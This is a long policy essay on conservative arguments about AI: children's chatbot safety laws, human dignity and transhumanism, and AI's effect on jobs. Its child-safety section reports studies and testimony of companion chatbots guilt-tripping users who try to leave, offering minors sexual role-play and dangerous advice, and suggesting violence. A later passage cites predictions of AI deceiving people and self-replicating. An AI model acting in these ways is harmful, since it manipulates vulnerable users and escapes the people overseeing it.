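Hawley invited several parents, including Garcia, to testify before his Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, said that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to "a confidant and then a suicide coach". A mother from Texas, who appeared as Jane Doe, said that her autistic son had begun to harm himself after using Character.AI, and that a chatbot had suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She said that when she sued, the company tried to force her into private arbitration and argued that its terms capped its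 liability at $100.

Testimony like this is evidence rather than a finding, and politicians have blurred the difference. When the GUARD Act passed committee, Senator Hawley's office stated the families' allegations as fact, writing in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) of children who died or hurt themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots".

### What studies of minors show

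Many teenagers use these products. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants to keep companion chatbots away from minors, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Roughly a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. But 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends, which does not suggest that chatbots are replacing friendship for most teenagers.

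In 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford posed as teenagers on popular AI companion apps and had little trouble getting sexual role-play and dangerous advice. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that when users said goodbye, companion apps responded more than a third of the time with guilt, neediness or some other tactic to keep them talking. This finding directly supports the claim that companies build these products to hold attention.

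It is much less clear whether the products make minors lonelier or more suicidal. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants were adults, and lonely people may have used it more. Ryan McBain and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that about 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that more than nine in ten of them thought it helped. This is weak evidence that the advice was good, since people would also feel helped by a chatbot that flattered them. Still, a law that bars teenagers from chatbots could take something useful from those who have nobody else to ask.

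These studies justify rules against specific behaviour, such as sexual role-play with minors or guilt-tripping a child who wants to log off. They provide weaker grounds for a complete ban.

### The GUARD Act and Georgia's law

The version of Hawley's bill now before the U.S. Congress, the *GUARD Act* (2026), would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, even if their parents consent. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing attachment, inviting emotional disclosures, or presenting itself as a character or a sentient being. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough.

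Other provisions would require all chatbots to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and bar them from posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It would become a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence.

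The committee narrowed the bill before approving it. According to Roll Call, the earlier version also required age checks for general-purpose chatbots and would have criminalised offering one that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. Adam Raine, whose case did most to publicise the issue, used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Whether the narrower bill would require age checks for ChatGPT depends on whether a court thinks it simulates an emotional relationship when a user confides in it.

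The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026, and there was no sign of a floor vote by mid-November. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Another of Hawley's measures has better prospects. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that senators had included a measure by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. It would let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. In November the two senators also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into arbitration, the practice Jane Doe had complained about. The law professor Myriam Gilles told their subcommittee that victims gain little from new rights to sue if companies can move the cases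 out of public view.

Georgia, where Republicans control the legislature and the governor's office, has already enacted a law. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* takes effect on 1 July 2027 and lets minors keep using companion chatbots, but regulates how the chatbots behave. If an operator knows or should know that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from

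- simulating a romantic or sexual relationship with the minor;
- encouraging the minor to keep secrets from parents or to rely only on the chatbot;
- acting hurt or lonely when the minor tries to leave; or
- using excessive praise or unpredictable rewards to prolong use.

The chatbot must also remind a minor every hour that it is not a person. Operators must have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide and referring users to a crisis line. They are required to check users' ages only for features that can produce sexually explicit content. The state's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, counting each day and each affected user separately.

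National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026) rates Georgia's law as more demanding than those of other states. Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy, adds that the law applies to chatbots inside larger platforms, including those of Meta and Google. It also fits the studies better than the GUARD Act does, since it prohibits the tactics that the Harvard researchers documented. One weakness is that it requires no general age check, so a company can argue that it had no way of knowing a user was 13. Georgia's law and the GUARD Act both leave enforcement to government lawyers and give families no new right to sue.

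Many states besides Georgia have taken up chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 that year, in 37 states. An earlier count by the same organisation, *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), found that Democrats had introduced 53 percent of the bills it covered and Republicans 46 percent. The U.S. House has passed its own package on children's online safety, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

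### Speech, privacy and parents

Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the GUARD Act's language is too broad, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported. This raises a real constitutional problem, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors on the grounds that minors have free speech rights too. Supporters of age checks can point to the Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. The GUARD Act's rules on sexual content are close to the Texas law, but its ban on AI companions is closer to the California one because the definition could include a fictional character in an interactive story. Georgia's legislators avoided much of this problem by exempting video game characters that only talk about the game.

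Age checks also take some privacy from adults, because a company has to ask everyone for proof of age to keep minors out. Hawley's bill would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it and never sell it, and the New Atlantis essay by Littlejohn and others says that advances in cryptography are making age checks easier. Those are sensible answers, but companies do lose data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord admitted that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' photographs of identity documents, many of which people had submitted to prove their age. The GUARD Act would let companies hire outside firms to do the checking, as Discord did, though they would remain liable.

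The objection about parental choice should trouble conservatives most, because it rests on their own premise that parents have authority over their children. If they do, why should Congress forbid a mother to let her shy 17-year-old practise conversation with a chatbot? In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes money from technology companies, but the objection doesn't depend on her.

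Hawley's side can reply that parents cannot supervise a private conversation on a phone, and that a ban spares each family from having to set limits alone. This is a good argument for making a ban the default, but not for refusing parents any say. The comparison with alcohol does not support refusing them either, since many states let parents serve alcohol to their own children. A ban with a parental exception would fit Hawley's own argument better, but it would be weaker in practice because tired parents would give their permission.

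McQue found that companies were trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the industry had mounted a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" before the committee vote. But Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, before any federal law required it, which makes it hard for the industry to say that separating minors from adults is impossible.

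### How far the argument goes

Protecting children is a good argument for regulating products and making companies pay when those products do harm. It does not require anyone to slow AI development, which helps explain why people on both sides of the Republican quarrel accept it. Even Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

For the same reason, the argument does little to show whether people could lose control of much more advanced AI. A company could keep every minor away from its chatbots and still build an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. The GUARD Act would not address that problem, and it would bar the attorney general from writing rules on the development or general operation of AI systems beyond the bill's own requirements.

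Hawley seems to recognise the limit. In September 2026, he and Blumenthal wrote to Senate leaders asking for a vote on their separate bill to test advanced models. In the letter, which Solender obtained, they based their case on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites.

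## What do conservatives mean when they say AI threatens human dignity?

Hawley's bills to protect children would still let companies build almost anything for adults. The argument about human dignity goes further because it condemns what some of those companies are trying to achieve. Conservatives who make this argument believe that everyone has equal worth, and that human limits, including weakness and death, help make people good and keep them equal. They say that a project to overcome those limits ranks some people above others, and that political equality loses its basis once a society accepts the ranking.

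### Hawley's speech

Hawley gave the best-known version of the argument that AI threatens human dignity at NatCon on 4 September 2025. WORLD noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Trump at an event down the street later that day.

Hawley began his speech with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who looks for a way to escape death. Gilgamesh finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home still mortal. Hawley took the moral to be that people's dignity is inseparable from their frailty. He explained at the end of the speech that people learn humility from their frailty and perseverance from their shortcomings, and that suffering makes them compassionate towards others who suffer.

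Much of this is plausible, but it needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ways of overcoming human limits. Hawley doesn't object to spectacles or anaesthetics, which also overcome such limits. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative website, draws the line between healing people and "directing human evolution itself". That distinction is clear enough for designing a child's genes, but less helpful for a drug that slows ageing, which would arguably do both.

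Hawley then claimed that transhumanists' contempt for weakness "turns out to be a disdain for humanity itself". He said that farmers and construction workers live by their bodies, so they have no place in a utopia "where all is silicon". This is the weakest step in the speech, because someone can hate a weakness without despising the people who have it, as an oncologist can hate cancer without despising patients. Hawley needed evidence that transhumanists look down on ordinary people, and he looked for it in Julian Huxley's work.

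Huxley was a British biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Hawley quoted his remark that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and took the few to be an elite that would lead everyone else. He also quoted Huxley's wish for "quality of people, not mere quantity". Hawley was right to be suspicious given Huxley's eugenics, but "a few of us" refers to the people who had so far understood humanity's place in evolution. Huxley went on to write that the whole species could transcend itself, not just an individual here and there. The line about quality comes from a plea to limit population growth. Hawley said that today's transhumanists share Huxley's elitism, but he did not name any of them.

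*The Trouble With Transhumanism*, an article in the religious magazine First Things, offers better evidence than Hawley did of the ranking he warned about. It quotes the transhumanist writer Kyle Munkittrick, who looked forward to a system that would grant rights according to "varying degrees of personhood" instead of common humanity. On that view, a person with severe dementia might have fewer rights than a healthy gorilla. The article also concedes that Munkittrick's world will almost certainly never fully arrive.

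Hawley connected transhumanism to AI by saying that "AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe". This shifted his argument from what engineers want to what their products do. He said that AI would put millions out of work and give still more power to people who already have too much. He also predicted a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans would rule "imperfect" ones, but he did not explain how chatbots or self-driving trucks would lead to one. The claim about power is much stronger and does not depend on transhumanism, since an AI monopoly would threaten self-government just as much if its owners rejected transhumanist goals.

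Hawley concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", because the republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He used "transhumanism" to mean both the belief that superior people deserve superior rights and the wish to live to 150. His conclusion is true almost by definition for the first sense but false for the second, since a free country can tolerate citizens who want to live that long.

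In practice, Hawley's target was corporate power. He proposed reserving most jobs for humans, giving people property rights in their data, having the government inspect the most advanced AI systems, protecting children and leaving states free to regulate. None of these measures would restrict brain implants or the editing of embryos. Some companies already sell tests that rank IVF embryos by their genes, which is much closer to the caste system he described than anything ChatGPT does.

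### Bovard's babies and Allen's smartphones

Rachel Bovard, who had opened the conference two days earlier, was more interested in reproduction. According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), she advised any young men of the tech right who were intrigued by "gene-optimizing, bio-augmented, lab grown CRISPR babies" (CRISPR is a gene-editing technique) to "throw away your phones and talk to more girls". Her joke presumably meant that parents should accept a child instead of ordering one to specification. This version of the argument specifically targets fertility technology, and AI is at most one of that technology's tools.

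Joe Allen, the "War Room" contributor, defines transhumanism much more broadly. In a passage from *Dark Aeon* that appears in Houston Public Library's catalogue, he calls it "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and says that for now it consists of "billions using smartphones". That definition includes nearly everyone at NatCon. Something so common is hard to dismiss as a fringe concern or to prohibit by law.

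Allen is also kinder about motives than Hawley, whose speech has only human villains. Allen can write of "good people constructing a digital abomination" because his argument does not require anyone to despise the common man. Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes Allen's prediction that a sufficiently advanced AI would "blow humans away" at persuasion, deception and military strategy, and could replicate if allowed to improve its own code. Humans would then lose their place in the world even if no billionaire wanted to rule them.

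### Is transhumanism a fringe idea?

Some conservatives thought the subject was a distraction. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, which appeared the same month, calls transhumanism a "fringe notion". It argues that conservatives have been looking for a new enemy since communism fell, and that Hawley needs a frightening one to sell a populism that would help unions and cripple the technology industry. The article says the word "transhumanism" covers both ordinary technological growth and the habits of Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur trying not to age. It considers Johnson's antics bizarre but mostly harmless, and says Trump's voters were angry about immigration and "wokeness" instead. It also mocks Bovard for calling transhumanism "boring" while describing it as "an existential threat to human dignity straight from the mephitic boardrooms of hell".

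The criticism of Hawley's vocabulary is fair, but the ideas are not fringe among the people who run AI companies. Several have published them. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Sam Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and that merging with machines was probably the best outcome available. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones were telling people what to do. Allen would agree, but with horror. In a 2025 essay, Altman predicted that many people would live much as before, while some would choose to "plug in".

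Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggests that AI could help double the human lifespan and give people far more control over their own biology. Both men fit Bovard's definition of transhumanism as the belief that technology can enhance human capacities "beyond current human limitations".

None of these essays supports the charge of contempt, however. Altman and Amodei do not write that enhanced people should govern the rest, or that ordinary people are worth less. Amodei discusses how to get the benefits to poor countries, and he criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He calls it dangerous to think about technological goals in religious terms, a warning that a NatCon speaker could almost have given. Hawley was right that some people at the top of the industry hold transhumanist hopes, but he did not show that they despise anyone.

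In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, the Catholic ethicist Camosy (2026) acknowledges that transhumanism has a "foothold" in Silicon Valley, but he thinks many people at the AI labs share his church's view of the human person.

AI's critics are not alone in attributing their opponents' views to a philosophy. A year after the article on "paranoia", Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, accused Trump's allies of "test-driving an internal boogeyman" of their own by blaming effective altruism for any scepticism about unrestrained AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

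### The false god

"We are, when all is said and done, creatures—not gods," Hawley told NatCon. For a Christian, this is a claim about the order of the world, in which God made people and people made the machine. In this view, anyone who looks to the machine for eternal life or final judgement has put it in God's place, which the Bible calls idolatry. Catholic Review reports that Catholic scholars have described transhumanism as "a modernist heresy", though it says transhumanism is still largely science fiction.

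At least one engineer, Anthony Levandowski, took the idea literally. Levandowski, who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it a few years later. The church got far more attention from journalists than from worshippers, and it would be a mistake to judge the industry by it.

Believers do not need such examples, because idolatry includes trusting something man-made for what only God can give. Vance's unease about people who mourn a chatbot or ask one for marital advice belongs to the same tradition. The argument is limited as politics because it mainly persuades people who already share the faith, and the First Amendment would stop Congress from outlawing a false religion. But it explains why better AI will not reassure these critics, because a machine that answered every question correctly would be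 a more tempting idol.

### Does equality need God?

Hawley ties the religious claim to a political one. He said that Americans recognise a single God and therefore refuse to be ruled by any person or class. He developed this argument in a June 2026 speech to American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to side with workers. First Things published the speech as *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*. In it, he argues that rights are gifts "from the hand of God", not privileges for the strong to win, and that people are "made in the image of God".

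If human worth comes from God, it doesn't depend on intelligence, and a more intelligent machine can't take it away. This is an advantage over secular accounts, which often rest human worth on some ability that varies, such as reason. First Things' *The Human Dignity Conspiracy* lists philosophers' complaints about dignity, including that the concept is hopelessly vague and that science cannot confirm it. Even so, it notes, staunch defenders of science such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett seem to regard some idea of dignity as a practical necessity. Heritage Foundation's *Imago DEI* traces egalitarian values to "a long, albeit now usually secularized, Christian moral legacy". That history may well be right, but people can keep a belief after giving up their ancestors' reasons for it.

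The political claim needs only the modest premise that greater ability gives nobody a right to rule. Thomas Jefferson made this point without appealing to scripture in an 1809 letter, writing that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over anyone else's person or property. Jefferson violated this principle by enslaving hundreds of people, but the principle is sound. In 2004, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a similar secular argument against transhumanism. He suggested that its first victim might be equality, and asked what rights enhanced people would claim against those left behind.

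The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied the following year that people already differ greatly in health and talent and still have equal rights. That is a good answer only if the differences stay modest. Adults think a toddler's life is worth as much as their own, but they do not let toddlers vote. Beings that outthought humans by a similar margin might respect human life and still see no reason to let humans govern themselves.

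So equal worth and self-rule can both be defended without religion, although the case for self-rule looks weaker. A secular reader has much less reason to accept that trying to defeat death is wrong in itself, and could reject that idea while agreeing with everything Hawley said about power.

### Borrowing from the pope

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of church teaching on how to safeguard the human person in the age of AI. Leo wrote that technical progress without moral and social progress will "end up turning against humanity", and he rejected transhumanism. He also warned that people who make efficiency the ultimate measure of value begin to see themselves as projects to optimise. The consultant Devan Patel argues in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026),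 that much of this will sound familiar to the populist right.

Hawley cited the encyclical within days, in a speech to American Compass. He said Leo had urged people to reject the temptation to build a Tower of Babel instead of a city that promotes human dignity. In Genesis, the builders of Babel want a tower that reaches heaven, so the image also evokes the false-god argument. Leo was an odd authority for Hawley to cite, because Hawley is a Protestant and had spent much of the speech praising the Puritans, who loathed the papacy.

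A year earlier, in May 2025, Vance, a Catholic, said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the church was, according to Patel. When the encyclical appeared, he had read only parts of it but said "it sounds very profound", as quoted in Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). Three days after its release, in his speech to the Air Force Academy, he endorsed Leo's concerns about warfare.

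Vance took up only part of Leo's warning, though. Leo said that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems" (Scanlon, 2026, *Washington Roundup*). Vance left out the other irreversible decisions, which could extend well beyond warfare. Leo also asked lawmakers for "adequate regulatory tools" (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*), and in August he told Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*). A few weeks later, Vance dismissed the AI companies' own appeal for regulation as a Trojan horse. Patel admits that Leo's worries about concentrated wealth and power "sit uneasily" with the administration's deregulation, and that the two sides also differ on military AI.

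Catholic policy experts told Flores that the encyclical was shaping talks in Congress about children's safety and labour. They may be right, but they have an interest in believing it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the GUARD Act more than three weeks before the encyclical came out. Hawley and Vance have mostly used Leo to support positions they already held. People in the technology industry have also sought to associate themselves with him. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the launch at the Vatican, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a photograph of Leo greeting him there. Bill Gates later endorsed the encyclical, according to McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026).

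### The case that AI serves human flourishing

At NatCon, Hawley mocked AI's supporters for claiming that it "will save the world". The phrase comes from the title of a 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, who imagines an endlessly patient tutor for every child and faster progress in science and medicine. He describes AI as code that people own and control, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, AI serves human dignity by letting ordinary people do what only the gifted or the rich could do before.

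Religious conservatives have their own version of this reply. The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?* draws on Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, who argued in 1965 that the two accounts of Adam's creation in Genesis describe two sides of human nature. One Adam is contemplative, while the other, created in God's image, gains dignity through his task of taking dominion over the world. Invention would then be part of what God made people for. Jay Richards, a conservative Christian writer, called transhumanism "anti-human" in a lecture reported by Mind Matters (2023), but he warned against a reactionary response to every technology transhumanists like, and gave AI as an example of one that could do good.

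Hawley has moved towards this view. In June 2026 he called AI a tool, which is far from saying that it serves transhumanist goals whatever its makers believe. He also said that AI, "left to itself", would "choose the appetite", which makes much more sense as a claim about the companies that own AI than about a tool.

Hawley and Andreessen still disagree about what flourishing is. Andreessen's examples are mostly of people who know more, live longer and have more. Hawley cares more about whether a man can support a family by his own work and has a say in how he is governed. No experiment will decide between these views, but many uses of AI don't require choosing between them. A blind woman who uses an AI system to read her post aloud overcomes a human limit and depends less on other people. Although Hawley said at NatCon that transhumanists dislike any need that makes them dependent on others,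 he would be unlikely to tell her to give the system up.

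## What do conservatives say AI will do to workers?

Hawley wants a man to be able to support a family by his own work. Conservatives who doubt that such work will exist make two claims, often without separating them. They say that AI will remove jobs faster than new ones appear, and that even generous government payments would not make up for the loss, because work gives people independence, helps them to marry and earns them standing in their community. The first claim can be tested with labour statistics. The second could be true even if AI never causes mass unemployment, though it would matter much less in that case.

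### The source of the forecast

In his September 2025 NatCon speech, Hawley said the prospect of "millions of Americans out of work" was not a conspiracy theory, because technology executives were predicting it. He cited an unnamed chief executive who thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

The executive was Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In an interview published on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10-20 percent in one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Senator Josh Hawley reported this fairly, though he gave only the far end of the range. His office was less careful that November, when its *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) quoted him as saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10-20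 percent, the figure Amodei gave.

Amodei gave Axios no calculation to support his forecast that AI can do half of all junior office work. He knows the technology well, but he also sells it, and the forecast is good advertising. However, he suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3 percent of their revenue to spread the gains, which he admitted was against his own interest.

Amodei has since changed his account more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people might expand the remaining 10 percent and become far more productive. In June he again warned of lasting job losses, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. A month later his head of economics,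 Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent, and that he did not expect it to do so within a year. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

Amodei's forecast is also about office jobs. Hawley moved directly from it to truck drivers, factory workers and Wendy's staff, none of whom Amodei had been talking about. Bannon stayed closer to the forecast, telling Axios for the same article that entry-level administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30 were "going to be eviscerated".

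### What the labour data show

The best evidence on young workers comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared how employment in each group had changed since the release of ChatGPT.

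They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups while growing by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them.

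So Amodei and Bannon seem to have picked the right group of workers, but the effect is much smaller than the forecast and might not be due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had started to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they control for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The Harvard economist David Deming suspects remote work is the cause. He pointed out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson's team replies that the gap remains when they control for remote work and has continued to widen.

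Unemployment figures are more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when a new class is looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when the study included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started looking.

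This contradicts the Stanford study less than it seems to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead counts as employed, so an occupation can stop hiring young people without much effect on unemployment. That would still be a serious loss for the graduate, but not mass joblessness. *Class of 2026*, from the left-leaning think tank EPI, adds that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, which suggests that something other than AI is weakening the job market.

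European researchers see a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment is not noticeably different at firms that use AI heavily. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also finds fewer career starters in exposed occupations and stable employment overall.

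One American study would support the populists' argument better than Amodei's forecast does. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the occupations where people use AI most. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant decline. If they are right, AI is already slowing wage growth for the people Hawley talks about. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting through hiring rather than base pay, so the wage result needs confirming.

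### Will new work replace the old?

Economists have good historical reason to doubt that machines cause lasting unemployment. Automation makes goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and somebody has to produce those things. New technology also creates occupations that nobody had imagined. David Autor of MIT and his colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But they also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than in the decades before.

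Vance made the same case in 2025 using the example of the cash machine, which people expected to replace bank tellers. The number of tellers grew for about three decades after the machines spread, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. But the number fell sharply once customers could bank on their phones.

Past machines took over some tasks, and people moved to others. The economists' argument would fail if AI could do the new jobs too, which is what Amodei meant by a general substitute for labour. McCrory answers that there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude, Anthropic's model, can yet do every task. That is reassuring about 2026, but it is weak evidence about what a model several years more capable could do.

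In his June 2026 op-ed, Hawley accepted part of the economists' case, writing that automation in some fields might open up opportunities in others, but he called this "cold comfort" to people who cannot follow the investment to a new industry or town. That argument is much easier to defend than his prediction at NatCon that self-driving vehicles would put drivers out of work "near instantly", because a country can gain jobs overall while a 50-year-old driver never finds another good one.

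The administration replies that AI is already bringing investment and work. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners, and said it would create more than 100,000 American jobs. His AI Action Plan called for training more electricians and air-conditioning technicians to build such sites. These are well-paid jobs for people without degrees, which populists say they want, but most of them end when construction does. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that about 1,500 people were building Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, but that it would need only about 100 permanent staff. Hawley had asked at NatCon whether the replacement jobs would be "sweeping floors at a data center".

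### Why a cheque would not be enough

Hawley thinks it would be a disaster if AI took most jobs, even if the government paid everyone a comfortable income. He told NatCon that a man with no work cannot support a wife or children or enjoy any independence, and "is not free". In the June speech published by First Things, he called universal basic income a "hollow answer" that would keep displaced workers "fed and quiet" while a few people grew richer than anyone in history. He thinks paying people not to work would degrade them and make their problem worse.

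The most political of these arguments is about independence. People who live on a payment depend on whoever controls it, and people whose labour nobody needs cannot strike. Amodei made a similar point to Axios, saying that democracy relies on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value".

There is decent evidence that losing factory jobs reduces marriage. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2019 that where import competition destroyed men's factory jobs, fewer young people married and more children grew up in poor single-parent homes. But those men lost income as well as work, so the study cannot show that cash payments would have failed to help.

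Research on standing in the community gives Hawley less support. Unemployed people are much less happy than their loss of income alone would predict, which supports him. But Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. Failing to do what others expected of them had apparently made them unhappy. If so, part of the harm might disappear in a society where few people worked. A three-year American trial backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month, and the cash did not seem to degrade them. They worked only about an hour a week less than a comparison group. But jobs were plentiful during the trial, so it could not test Hawley's scenario.

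His argument is also hard to reconcile with his own account of dignity. If everyone has equal worth as a creature of God, a man who loses his job loses none of it. Pope John Paul II addressed this problem in his 1981 encyclical on labour, where he taught that work has value because a person does it, rather than a person having value because he works. In a March 2025 speech transcribed by The Singju Post, Vance supported the opposite policy by quoting the same encyclical's line that through work man must "contribute to the continual advance of science and technology".

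### A break with the free market, and with the left

Hawley rejects the view, held by most Republicans for decades, that employers should decide how to use machines and that growth would take care of displaced workers. He told American Compass that some in his party believe the country grew rich by letting "the gods of capitalism work their will", and that "it simply is not so". His counterexamples were the eight-hour day, the end of child labour and the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave public land to settlers. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! had called his NatCon speech "thoroughly Down Wing", its label for hostility to technological progress.

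Hawley's attack on cash payments also breaks with free-market thinking. Milton Friedman, the economist Reagan-era Republicans most admired, proposed a negative income tax in 1962, under which the government would top up low incomes with cash. Friedman liked cash because it let the poor make their own choices and did not interfere with the labour market. Hawley wants the government to intervene in the labour market so that people will not need cash payments.

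Left-wing supporters of universal income also care about freedom, but they worry about dependence on employers, while Hawley worries about dependence on the state and the companies that fund it. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, for example, argues that a guaranteed income frees people to refuse a bad job, and to study or care for relatives.

Most proposals from Democrats in Congress are more modest. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a fund for workers, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Both plans are based on the assumption that displaced people will work again, which Hawley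 could accept.

### Counting layoffs and keeping drivers

Hawley's main bill on jobs would only gather information. The U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which he introduced with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner on 5 November, would require major companies and federal agencies to report how AI is affecting their workforces. The Labor Department would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, retraining and hiring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025).

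It is sensible to include hiring, since that is where the Stanford study found the damage. But companies would have to judge which changes AI had caused. An executive may blame AI for cuts he wanted to make anyway, or hide AI's role to avoid controversy. It is also hard to count the people a firm would otherwise have hired.

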